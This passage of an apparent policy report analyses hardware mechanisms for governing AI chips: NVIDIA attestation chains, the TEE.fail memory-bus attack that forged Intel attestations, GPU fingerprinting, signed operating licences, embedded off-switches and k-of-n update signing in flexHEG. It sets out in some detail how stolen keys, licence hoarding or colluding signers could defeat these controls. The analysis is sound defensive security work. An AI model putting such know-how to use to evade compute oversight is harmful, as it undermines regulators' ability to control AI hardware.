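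*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), presents attestation as the way to confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing". But the evidence consists of signatures that trace back to the vendor. Attestation can reveal that someone else replaced the firmware after NVIDIA approved it, but not that NVIDIA approved firmware it should have refused or certified a chip that does not exist. This matters little to a cloud customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but a government that fears the manufacturer might cooperate with a rival state still lacks the assurance it wanted.

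Outsiders also have trouble identifying the part of the chip that holds the key. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different internal processors as the one that performs attestation. They consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors lie inside the boundary that customers trust. Inspectors from a rival state would not share that trust, so they would need to know which processor to examine.

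The checks are also timed to suit their original purpose. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which suits a customer whose data stays encrypted afterwards. An inspector who wants to know three months later whether the chip has restarted with different firmware would have to request a new attestation.

### What a thief could do with each key

The consequences of a theft depend on which key the thief gets. The following table lists the consequences for each key, inferred from the structure of NVIDIA's chain. Nobody has published evidence that any of these thefts has happened.

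| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could do | Cost of putting it right |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's identity key | Impersonate that chip from another machine | The genuine chip loses its identity |
| NVIDIA's provisioning key | Certify any number of nonexistent chips | Every chip certified with that key needs a new certificate |
| NVIDIA's root key | Build an entire false chain | Every verifier needs a new root and every chip a new chain |
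| The key that signs reference values | Approve altered firmware, if it also gets past secure boot | NVIDIA has to sign the genuine reference values again |
| The revocation service | Hide a theft, or make honest chips fail | Verifiers have to repeat every check since the takeover |

In the cost formula *F* + *N* × *c* / *p*, extracting identity keys from chips one at a time keeps *c* high, because each chip needs its own physical attack. With a stolen provisioning key, *c* is close to zero and the attacker pays little more than the one-off cost *F*. The most damaging thefts would therefore take place in an office or factory rather than the data centre, so enclosures around the chips would not prevent them.

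The usual defence against a stolen key is revocation, in which the signer of a certificate announces that nobody should accept it any more. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports the current status of device identity certificates. Verifiers also look up the status of the certificates behind the reference values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists three possible answers for these certificates, "good", "revoked" and "unknown". The verifier checks that the answer is fresh, so that nobody can replay an old "good" after a revocation.

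Revocation starts only after someone discovers that a chip's identity key has been stolen. Until then, the thief's signatures are as valid as the chip's own, and the service reports the certificate as good. The best sign of theft would probably be the same identity being used in two places at once, but a careful thief would switch off the genuine chip first.

NVIDIA can't simply issue a revoked chip a new identity key, because the key is in fuses that nobody can change. If a thief copied the keys of 500 chips without the owner's knowledge, revoking those keys would also take away the identity of the 500 genuine chips. For a cloud customer, that would mean replacements under warranty. If an operating licence depended on attestation, the owner's chips could stop working because of the theft.

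If a verifier accepts chips whose revocation status is "unknown", a thief has a reason to block access to the revocation service. If it rejects them, every chip in a data centre can fail the check when NVIDIA's service has an outage. For enforcement, the sensible rule is probably to accept "unknown" for a short grace period, although a revoked chip would also pass during that time.

### When honest chips fail

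According to NVIDIA, reference values cover the GPU's hardware configuration, its state during start-up, its operating conditions, its firmware and parts of its driver. The more an attestation covers, the harder it is to hide a change, but harmless changes can also make it fail, even when there is no attacker.

To avoid unnecessary returns of some GPUs of the H100's generation, NVIDIA introduced a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. A repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change, and with certain driver versions it could fail attestation. NVIDIA told customers that such failures were not a security vulnerability. An inspector who saw only the failed check could not have told a repaired chip from an altered one without asking NVIDIA.

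NVIDIA can also withdraw approval from software it has already signed. According to its troubleshooting guide, if the certificate behind a set of reference values is revoked, users can no longer use that driver or firmware version and must switch to another. This is a good way to retire firmware with a known flaw, but it also lets NVIDIA decide which versions are acceptable for every customer at once. If a regulator required attestation, that power would become a form of regulation exercised by a company that also sells the chips.

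NVIDIA states that when it runs these checks, it collects each GPU's unique identity and the IP address behind each request, and that it deletes the data when it no longer needs them for the service, security or troubleshooting. An IP address often roughly indicates location. A Chinese or European data centre that attested every chip once a day would therefore send an American company a fairly good inventory of its hardware, even if the checks were meant to reassure somebody else.

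Some owners can avoid the daily contact. Petrie and Aarne mention that NVIDIA supports checking chips against a stored table of public keys on machines with no outside connection. The stored table keeps the inventory private, but it goes out of date, so the machine will accept a revoked chip until somebody brings a new copy.

### What the proposals take for granted

The proposals for AI chips vary widely in how they treat the identity key. The 2024 IAPS report divides location verification into measuring how far away a chip is and proving which chip replied, and concentrates on the first. For the second, it assumes that the chip can keep its secret key confidential, an assumption common to all remote attestation schemes, and refers readers to the CNAS report on hardware security. It notes many open questions about the cryptography and leaves them to later research. On the four-degree scale,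 this counts as naming the key as an assumption.

A later IAPS implementation memo describes chip identity in more detail. The manufacturer would issue each chip a signed certificate during production, and the chip would store it in a Trusted Platform Module, a standard component for protecting keys. The certificates would let chips and landmark servers identify each other, and a chip registry could link each identity to the chip's ownership history.

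Most AI accelerators can't run the exchange with a server themselves, so the host machine's main processor (CPU) has to do it for them. The IAPS memo therefore requires that the CPU only pass on messages the accelerator has signed, and that it be unable to copy the accelerator's credentials or use them remotely. This requirement is right because a CPU that only passes on signed messages can delay or discard them but can't forge a reply. The memo does not explain how to enforce the requirement on a CPU the attacker owns, though it notes that newer designs place the CPU and the accelerator close together, which limits how far apart an attacker can move them.

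Petrie and Aarne come closest to analysing the manufacturer's role. In flexHEG, the guarantee processors of different chips must recognise one another before they exchange data. Each processor could request the other chips' public keys from an outside authority or look them up in a local table. Petrie and Aarne note that the manufacturer would typically supply this table. For agreements between several countries, they suggest that each party that monitors the manufacturing process publish its own table, so that anyone can check whether the tables match.

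Comparing tables would work well against one part of the problem, keys certified for chips that don't exist. A verifier that checks only the certificate chain would accept these keys, because it accepts any key that NVIDIA has certified. With tables from three observers, an invented chip would appear in one table and be missing from the others. To get it into all three, the manufacturer would have to deceive every observer or persuade them all to cheat.

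However, comparing the tables can't show whether somebody kept a copy of a secret key, because the public key is the same in every table either way. That risk depends on how the key is generated. If factory equipment generates the key and writes it into the chip, the equipment, its operators and any backup may hold a copy. If the chip generates the key internally and only the public key leaves it, nobody at the factory needs to see the secret key. A key derived from the enclosure's own mesh, as in some flexHEG designs, would have the same advantage. Observers at the factory would need to confirm which method the manufacturer uses, which requires examining the chip's design as well as counting finished chips.

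One compromised device can also compromise messages between other devices. In the flexHEG protocol, each device encrypts what it sends with a single session key and gives that key to every device that should receive the data. This is efficient because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. But an attacker who controls one recipient has the session keys of all its sources, and can read their messages to other devices or forge new ones. Petrie and Aarne propose that each source occasionally sign a fingerprint of its past messages with its private key, which the recipients don't have. That would limit how long a forgery could go unnoticed, but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the data.

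### A cheap attack on the processors that vouch for GPUs

NVIDIA's protected mode needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's CPU, a protected area whose contents should stay secret even from whoever administers the machine. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that TEE-based verification software was probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. They thought it might suffice for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat it.

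In October 2025, researchers published a physical attack on server memory, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise in a conference poster, *TEE.fail*. Hobbyists can carry it out with second-hand equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. He puts the time required at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts it at about 15, and either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

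The affected products include most current servers. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. According to the announcement, two other physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already worked on the third generation. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from software running in the protected environment of AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

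On Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, researchers obtained the keys that the processor uses for its own attestations. With those keys, they could sign false statements about what any processor was running. According to the Ethereum forum post, one forged statement contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

As a result, Chuang and colleagues were also able to run GPU workloads without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation checks. They could also pass off an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this on two applications, a programming notebook and an interface to a language model, both built with a tool that relies on Intel's protected environment.

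The attack defeated the protections of all three chipmakers, as Schneier writes, but it defeated NVIDIA's indirectly. The GPU's identity key stayed in the GPU, and its signature was genuine. However, the CPU's statement about the software around the GPU was false, and NVIDIA's system relies on that statement to connect a signed GPU report to a particular protected workload.

For chip governance, the distinction limits the damage. An inspector who expects replies from 16,000 registered GPUs would still need a genuine signature from each, and a stolen CPU key can't produce any of them. The IAPS memo's design would also still work, as long as the accelerator signs with its own key and the CPU only passes the message on. Claims about the software surrounding a GPU are much less secure, because an attacker with one valid CPU key can sign false claims for other machines. Until somebody notices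 and Intel revokes the key, faking these claims for a large fleet takes little more effort than for a small one.

### Whose job it was to stop the attack

Intel replied to the research that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it also considers them out of scope and plans no mitigations.

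NVIDIA's own documents are harder to reconcile with the result. In an August 2025 white paper, published two months before the disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed "protection against basic physical attacks", such as devices that tap the server's memory, among the goals of the protected mode. They excluded only "sophisticated physical attacks". They also explained that the CPU makers' features protect data in the server's memory, so NVIDIA's goal depended on a protection that Intel and AMD do not promise.

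The CPU makers' position is reasonable for the product they sell. Chuang and colleagues explain that server TEEs are designed for data centres whose operators provide physical security. That assumption fails when others use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks use them this way, letting anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. Chip governance would do the same, because the operator is usually the suspected attacker and controls both the building and the operating system, as the attack requires.

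The finding also weakens the case for relying on such software in domestic regulation. Petrie and Aarne expected cheating to take an effort too large to hide, but one employee with a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment and a plausible reason to open a server might now be enough. The method still has some use against covert adversaries, because a company that cheated would risk a whistleblower and heavy penalties. Most of the deterrence would have to come from those penalties, since the hardware makes cheating only slightly more expensive.

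### Fixes so far

Nobody has repaired the affected processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the part responsible, so the researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A real fix would need new hardware, and they consider how to design strong memory protection at server scale an open research problem.

In the meantime, operators of blockchain networks have started checking where processors are. One method confirms that a machine is in a recognised cloud data centre. A stricter method accepts a processor only if it is on a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. The list would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen key, since the thief could no longer use it to fake machines that don't exist.

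Both remedies reintroduce trust in an operator. That helps a customer who trusts a large cloud company and worries about strangers, but not an inspector who suspects the cloud company. The approach could also become circular, because a location check needs a trustworthy signature, and a signature from the CPU is trustworthy only if somebody already knows that the CPU is in a safe place.

Gu and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's protected mode on an H100 GPU and reported the problems they found to the company. Switching the mode on cut the share of control registers that returned information to an outside program from 7.94 to 0.02 per cent, which still left 1,042 fields whose purpose NVIDIA has not published. They also found that the CPU and GPU encrypt the contents of their commands but leave most of the accompanying data readable, so an attacker who controls the server could track commands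 and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some of them. These weaknesses are much less serious than a stolen key. The work tested parts of the protected mode, but not the factory process that creates the keys or the services that vouch for them.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs without a stored key, because an attacker might extract one. They base this concern on research into laboratory instruments that edit or scan circuits, not on an extraction from an NVIDIA GPU. Extracting a key this way would cost far more than the attack on server memory, but a state with such a laboratory might think one chip's identity worth the expense.

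Their alternative relies on the same principle as the PUFs in some enclosures but needs no new hardware. A program makes the GPU's processing units compete to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint. The verifier also sends a seed, a random number that determines which threads compete and how long each waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so old answers can't be reused.

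Before a chip is sold, somebody runs the scheme's program on it with many seeds and records the results. After the sale, a trusted server sends the chip one of those seeds that hasn't been used in an earlier check, and confirms that the chip returns the right fingerprint in the expected time.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented NVIDIA H200 GPUs, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the registration record and used the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100 per cent.

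These are good results for a first attempt, but the sample is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 98.5 per cent, and an error rate of 1.5 per cent would mean 150 wrong answers in a fleet of 10,000 chips. The test was also easier than real use because it only required finding the closest match among 24 registered GPUs, and one of them was always correct. In the field, a verifier would have to reject unregistered GPUs and software that imitates a GPU, which the accuracy figures do not measure.

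Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable after transport, over a chip's lifetime and at different temperatures. Security is the largest gap. The scheme fails if an attacker can simulate the chip, or can run the program faster than the verifier expects and use the time saved to make the chip seem closer than it is. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so making the program just 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres through optical fibre and back. This illustrative calculation does not come from the paper, but it suggests that the present version could identify a chip much better than it could help to locate one.

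### The keeper of the fingerprint database

Fingerprints remove the need to trust a stored key, but they require trust in whoever keeps the registration records. Tee and Happel assume this keeper is trustworthy, referring to "trusted servers" without examining who would run them. The following analysis is an inference from their design.

The keeper of the fingerprint database could do more harm than the keeper of a list of public keys. Public keys aren't secret, so a thief gains nothing by copying the list. The fingerprint database contains the answers to all future challenges, so a thief could use it to impersonate any registered chip from an ordinary computer, without touching or simulating the chip. The database therefore has to be kept secret as well as accurate, and a single leak would affect the entire fleet. An attacker might find it much easier to steal the database than to extract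 thousands of keys.

Secrecy also rules out the remedy that Petrie and Aarne suggest for public keys, in which several parties publish their tables for comparison, because publishing these tables would reveal the answers. Each party could instead use its own secret seeds to register every chip, so that a dishonest keeper or a leak would affect only one set of records.

Registering a chip would take time because the verifier can use each seed only once. One challenge a day for three years requires 1,095 seeds. With eight runs per seed at 2.9 seconds each, registration would take about seven hours per chip. Registering with three independent keepers would take 21 hours, though a factory could process many chips at once. Weekly challenges would reduce the time to about an hour for each keeper, but would leave an owner six days between checks.

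Tee and Happel also suggest keeping a stock of different fingerprinting programs, some of which attackers have never seen. An attacker who had defeated every known program could still be caught by a hidden one. But the keeper can check a chip only with programs it ran during registration, so the hidden programs would have to exist before the chip was sold and stay secret for years afterwards, including from everyone at the factory where they ran.

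Chips already in use pose a separate problem because nobody recorded their fingerprints before sale. An inspector would have to visit each chip and confirm its identity in some other way, perhaps with the key that fingerprints are supposed to replace. A matching fingerprint also identifies only the chip, so the inspector would still need a signed report of which firmware it runs and a reason to trust the key that signed the report.

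## Operating licences, rule updates and who signs them

An attestation can reveal that a chip runs unapproved firmware, but the chip keeps working. A chip that requires an operating licence stops or slows down unless it has a signed, unexpired one. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides which chips run, and a thief who copies the key can keep any chip running.

### Licences and fixed sets

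RAND's working paper described two schemes. In offline licensing, a regulator signs a message that allows a specific chip to do a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts the computation it does and halts when it has used up the allowance. The chip needs no network connection, because the owner can deliver the message by any route, even on a memory stick.

CNAS's operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew, works in nearly the same way. CNAS compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software. The issuer could cut off an owner who acquired chips in breach of an export agreement or who refused a legally required check.

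RAND's other scheme, the fixed set, restricts networking instead of use. A chip exchanges data at high speed only with the other members of its set, so a buyer with thousands of chips could not combine them into one machine for training a frontier model. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends both schemes to US export officials. Fixed sets and slow outside connections would hinder unauthorised training, while offline licensing would enforce rules about who uses a chip and where.

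Chips in a fixed set have to recognise their partners but don't have to count anything. The set needs an authority mainly at the beginning, when somebody decides which chips belong together, so a government that regrets a sale can't stop the chips by withholding a renewal. Repairs are awkward too, because somebody must be able to admit a replacement chip, and a key that can do that could probably also merge two sets. An attacker without the key might try to join two supposedly separate clusters with a bridge device, an attack that flexHEG lists.

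### A licence delivered by firmware update

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal form of offline licensing that might reach existing chips within a year. Each licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles allowed, the chip's ID and a licence number. The regulator signs the file. After a secure boot, the chip does the following:

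1. It looks for a stored licence with its own ID, a plausible allowance and a higher number than any licence it has used before.
2. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It subtracts clock cycles from the meter as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

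Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six and a half days at 1.75 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a modern AI chip.

The chip must record used licences somewhere the owner can't erase them. Petrie suggests using the one-way fuses that also store the minimum firmware version, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. A chip with 100 spare bits that used one per licence would run out in less than two years of continuous use on licences like the example. For the bits to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, and longer in practice, because switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence. Longer licences use fewer fuses, but a regulator would have to wait longer to stop a chip.

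For chips without suitable memory, Petrie instead describes an exchange in which the chip generates a request containing random data at each start, and the regulator signs it. This prevents reuse of old licences, but every restart depends on the regulator being available.

Petrie lists eight attacks. An owner might reuse a licence, run many chips on one licence, or stockpile licences for later. The owner might also falsify the meter, find a way to use the chip without triggering the check, or disable the part that halts the chip. The last two attacks are loading altered or outdated firmware and obtaining the regulator's private key.

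To defend against a falsified meter, Petrie adopts RAND's idea of comparing several readings, and adds that a mismatch must carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance, because an attacker could otherwise keep trying. For the halting mechanism, Petrie says only that defences depend on how the manufacturer builds it. Petrie accepts that physical attacks would remain possible on existing hardware but expects them to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

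A more basic weakness is that the regulator's public key is inside the firmware, which only the manufacturer's signature protects. The manufacturer could release a version that replaces the regulator's key or removes the licence check. Petrie argues that chip makers should only distribute licences the regulator has signed, and should not decide who gets one, because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing. This stops a manufacturer from granting a licence by accident, but it could still override the regulator deliberately.

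Petrie warns that a thief with the firmware-signing key, or a manufacturer's employee who creates a modified version of the firmware, could defeat the scheme. An honest mistake could also defeat it. In 2021 NVIDIA put a limit on cryptocurrency mining into some graphics cards, and in March of that year it accidentally removed the limit from one of them by releasing a test driver that contained internal development code. Petrie expects the licence check to be simpler to build than that limit.

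### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single check in firmware with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls an essential function of the chip, such as sending data left or right at a junction. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, and an authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance, and subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance runs out, that part of the chip stops.

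An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100. The main aim is to stop a secret, non-state project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious case.

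Most of the listed attacks target the circuits, for example by inducing faults with voltage or lasers, editing the silicon, routing work around the blocks or inserting backdoors at the factory. In case somebody breaks the cryptography, Petrie suggests mixing in blocks of other types, some of which share a secret with the authoriser instead of checking a public-key signature. The authoriser would then have to protect a database with a secret for every such block, because a thief with a copy could forge licences for those blocks. The fingerprint database that Tee and Happel's scheme requires carries a similar risk.

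In the main design, the authoriser's public keys are hardwired into the circuit and cannot be replaced. The manufacturer therefore loses the power it has in the firmware design, but nobody can replace a stolen key either. If the private key leaks, chips with the matching public key will accept forged licences for as long as the chips work. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to cooperate in signing. In the firmware design, an update could replace a stolen key, although an owner who benefited from the theft would have little reason to install it.

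If somebody destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would never run again. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, each of which needs protection against theft.

The number of signatures needed also affects how well the signing key can be protected. To estimate the chance of a repeated random number, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Specialised hardware could manage this, and a design that signed requests in batches would need fewer signatures. But the key would be in constant use, so nobody could keep it offline. Petrie recommends hardware security modules, which sign with a key without revealing it. This makes the key difficult to copy, but the modules will sign whatever an authorised computer sends them. No person could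 review requests at this speed, so security would depend as much on the software that approves them as on the key.

Petrie also considers a broken connection between the chips and the authoriser, and suggests licences that last for days, plus satellite links or physical delivery in an emergency. Long licences would keep a data centre running without the connection, but would not help it restart after a power cut, because every allowance returns to zero when a chip switches off. An attacker who wanted to keep the chips idle would try to interrupt both the connection and the power.

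### Clocks and counters

A licence can expire after a certain time or after a certain amount of use. Expiry by date requires a clock that keeps running while the chip is in storage and that the owner can't set back. A use counter needs no such clock, but it doesn't advance while the chip is idle. Petrie and Aarne, who allow for either in flexHEG, note that with such a counter an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up licensed time, and suggest usage reports as a remedy. In the 2024 firmware design, the regulator could similarly demand an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

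Unused licences could add up to considerable operating time. If a company obtained weekly licences for 10,000 chips but left half of the chips idle for six months, it could run those 5,000 chips for another six months after the regulator stopped issuing licences. DeepSeek trained V3 on fewer than half as many chips as that, in less than a third of the time. An expiry date on each licence would make the saved licences useless, provided that the clock was reliable.

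Security blocks make it harder to hoard licences. Each licence works only for a random number that the block has just generated, so an owner can't save licences for later. The owner could still request several in a row to build up a large allowance, but the authoriser would see the requests, and the allowance would disappear when the chip lost power.

In flexHEG, licences would also keep owners from avoiding a new rule by not installing the update that contains it. Each licence would state the oldest version of the rules that the chip may still run. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could still ignore an update until the current licence expires, which could take up to three months with three-month licences, but that very frequent renewals would burden operators. They suggest delivering licences through data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction, so that an isolated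 data centre could receive frequent renewals without the risk of leaking anything.

The security blocks can't work that way, because they have to send their random numbers out first. Petrie estimates that this data comes to about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that sending it may worry the operators of isolated data centres.

### How flexHEG approves an update

Somebody must be able to change flexHEG's rules on chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if *k* of *n* parties have signed it. Their pseudocode takes the new firmware, a set of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table with the name and public key of each authorised signer, and the number *k*. It works like this:

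1. Compute a fingerprint of the firmware.
2. Skip any signature whose label is not in the table, or whose label has already counted.
3. Check each remaining signature on the fingerprint with the public key listed under that name.
4. Approve the update as soon as *k* names have valid signatures.

This is a sketch, not finished code, but its details matter because it defines who could rewrite the rules on every chip. The following points are inferences from the sketch, except where Petrie and Aarne raise them.

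The code counts names rather than keys. If the table listed the same public key under two names, its holder could submit one signature twice and count as two parties. This could happen through a clerical error or because an organisation registered twice under different names. A check for duplicate keys would be easy to add, but it would not detect two different keys belonging to the same organisation. *Part II* does not deal with either problem elsewhere, so the code relies on whoever compiles the table to list each organisation only once.

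The signatures cover only the firmware's fingerprint and have no expiry date, so the approval of an old version remains valid forever. An owner might therefore try to reinstall a version with weaker rules. Petrie and Aarne address this elsewhere by requiring rollback protection, which prevents a device from running firmware older than a version number held in secure memory. The minimum version in each licence provides a second barrier. Both protections work only if the version number is part of the firmware that the parties sign.

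Rollback protection does not restrict which chips can run an update. If the signers approve a relaxed version for one research laboratory, the same signatures will be valid on every chip with the same table, unless the firmware checks which device it is on. The signatures also do not record what kind of update they approve. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a parameter within a set range, so other code would have to decide which threshold applies.

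The procedure does not require the signers to publish what they approve. Any *k* of them could prepare a special version for a favoured customer, or a harmful one for a rival. A signature proves that a party approved an update, but it is much harder to prove that a party did not. Petrie and Aarne think such proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the party's key.

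They also intend updates to be able to change the list of signers and the number of votes required, which would help when replacing a stolen key or admitting a new member to a treaty. But in the pseudocode such an update needs the same *k* signatures as any other. Three of five signers could remove the other two, reduce the threshold to one and leave a single party in control. Petrie and Aarne suggest stricter approval for some types of update, which could prevent this if it applied to changes in the list. But if such changes needed all five signatures, a corrupt signer could veto its own removal.

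### Three signatures out of five

Suppose each signer has the same probability *p* of being compromised during some period, and that no shared weakness compromises several at once. The probability that an attacker controls enough keys to forge an approval is

*P*(forged) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

If an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of compromising each of five signers, and three must sign, the attacker's chance of success is about 0.12 per cent. With a single signer it would be 5 per cent, about 43 times as high.

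The threshold also determines how many signers it takes to block an update. When three of five must sign, any three can block an urgent repair by refusing. A signer that has lost its key or can't be reached has the same effect as one that objects. The next table uses invented figures and assumes that each signer independently has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised and a 10 per cent chance of failing to sign a needed repair.

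| Signatures required out of five | Chance of a forged approval | Refusals that block a repair | Chance of a blocked repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 41% |

Requiring three of the five signatures looks like a good compromise, but the result is sensitive to who holds the keys. If one organisation were listed as two of the five signers and used a single key for both, the chance of a forged approval would rise from 0.12 to 0.73 per cent.

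The figures for refusal are also less reliable than those for theft, because states don't refuse at random. A government might refuse to sign a repair that everyone needs in order to win a concession on something else, and its allies might do the same. An emergency procedure requiring fewer signatures would reduce this danger, but an attacker would then pretend there was an emergency.

### How states might share the power

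Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider what rival states would need in order to rely on the same hardware. They expect that an international body would eventually have to standardise the design and oversee production. For states that can't collaborate on one design, they describe chips with two guarantee processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc. Everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ.

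With this arrangement, neither bloc can secretly loosen the rules through its own processor. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie mention the extra cost, perhaps an increase from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Another drawback is that a bloc could lock the other's chips if it could make its own processor give a wrong answer, so each would have a veto over everyday operation as well as updates.

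Aarne and Petrie also discuss an exchange in which each bloc builds the protection for the other's chips, since each would want a barrier that the other couldn't get through. They find this promising for the enclosure but probably not feasible for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that built the processor might deliberately put flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

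An appendix presents consensus among the approvers of rule changes as a protection against abuse, with supermajorities as an alternative. It also discusses a baseline ruleset that would serve as a fallback and a "bill of rights". Petrie and Aarne explain in *Part II* that the baseline would let a chip run at reduced performance under rules that nobody could revoke. A state that fell out with the other signers would lose only some of its computing power.

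The right level for the baseline is hard to choose, because a generous one leaves little for the signers to govern and a very low one protects hardly anyone. Petrie and Aarne also point out that nobody could fix a security flaw in the baseline without the cooperation of the chip's user. A user who wanted to escape the rules would be the least likely to cooperate.

### What the designs leave open about the signer

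*Part II* names authorisation key theft as one of its six attacks on flexHEG, but none of its four scenarios includes it. Petrie and Aarne don't estimate who would attempt it or what it would cost, or explain how anyone would notice it. Their rule that several parties must sign, which they introduce to stop one actor from imposing excessive restrictions, would also make key theft harder. On the four-degree scale, they analyse the misuse of power by a single signer but only name key theft.

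Petrie's two sole-authored papers go further. The 2024 paper explains that someone who stole the signing key could generate licences that look authentic, and proposes that several regulators sign each licence. The 2025 paper treats theft and destruction of the key separately and gives countermeasures for both. This is short, but enough to count as analysis. None of the three documents reports a test of a signing system.

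| Question about the signer | Firmware licence (2024) | FlexHEG *Part II* (2025) | Embedded off-switch (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to store the key | Keep it secure; no method given | Several signers; no method given | Security modules, access controls, a different key for each batch |
| Dishonest signing staff | Only at the chip maker | Nothing | Several parties must cooperate |
| Legal compulsion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
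| Loss of the key | Nothing | Nothing specific, though *k* of *n* tolerates some losses | Backups in several places |
| Wrongful refusal | Nothing | Several approvers, irrevocable baseline | Outside the paper's scope |
| Clock or counter | Compare several readings | Secure clock, or a counter with usage reports | Several counters in each block |

Legal compulsion may be the most serious of these gaps, because it doesn't require anyone to break in or act dishonestly. A government could order a regulator or a company in its territory to sign a licence, approve an update or withhold either. The security module would work as intended, and the signature would be genuine. Adding signers would help only if they were subject to different governments.

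For export controls, this is arguably not a flaw, since the mechanism is meant to let a government stop the chips. That may satisfy the exporting country, but a foreign buyer has to weigh the risk that the government will use the same power in an unrelated dispute. Even in the exporting country, the power could affect owners who have done nothing wrong. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay licences more broadly if somebody discovered very dangerous capabilities in a frontier system. The 2024 paper leaves open which organisation would make such a decision, and the 2025 paper excludes authorisation decisions from its scope.

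A mistaken refusal that stopped a cluster of 16,000 chips for one day would cost about $770,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The owner might not even know the reason, because under the procedures in these papers, an owner who gets no answer can't tell whether the regulator refused the request, lost it or never received it.

One remedy, which none of the three documents proposes, would be to require a signed answer to every request, either a licence or a refusal with reasons that the owner could challenge in court. If no answer arrived, a separate body could grant a short extension. That body would need its own key and enough independence to disagree with the regulator. An owner trying to avoid the rules would keep requesting extensions, so the chip would also have to limit how many it accepts in a row.

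## Measuring what a chip computes, and the auditors this requires

An operating licence determines whether a chip runs, but rules such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations concern what the chip does while it is running. In flexHEG, the guarantee processor would check this, and Petrie and Aarne list five signals it could read. In the table, the weaknesses for memory and instructions come from Petrie and Aarne, and the others are inferences.

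| Signal | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model and data that the chip is working on | An attacker may be able to falsify readings taken over an external connection |
| Instructions | The operations that software told the chip to perform | Useful only if the chip follows them |
| Network traffic | How chips divide a task and who exchanges data with whom | Reveals little about work inside one chip |
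| Performance counters | Totals of operations and memory use | The figures come from the chip itself |
| Power use | The rough type and amount of work | Imprecise, though hard to fake without altering hardware |

Each chip in a large training run mostly multiplies matrices, as it would in many harmless tasks. The guarantee processor therefore also needs information about how data moves between chips.

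### Why the data path matters

A monitoring device installed alongside an AI chip depends on other components for its readings. For example, a card in a spare server slot could read the chip's memory, but its requests would pass through several parts of the server, and a sophisticated attacker might forge the replies.

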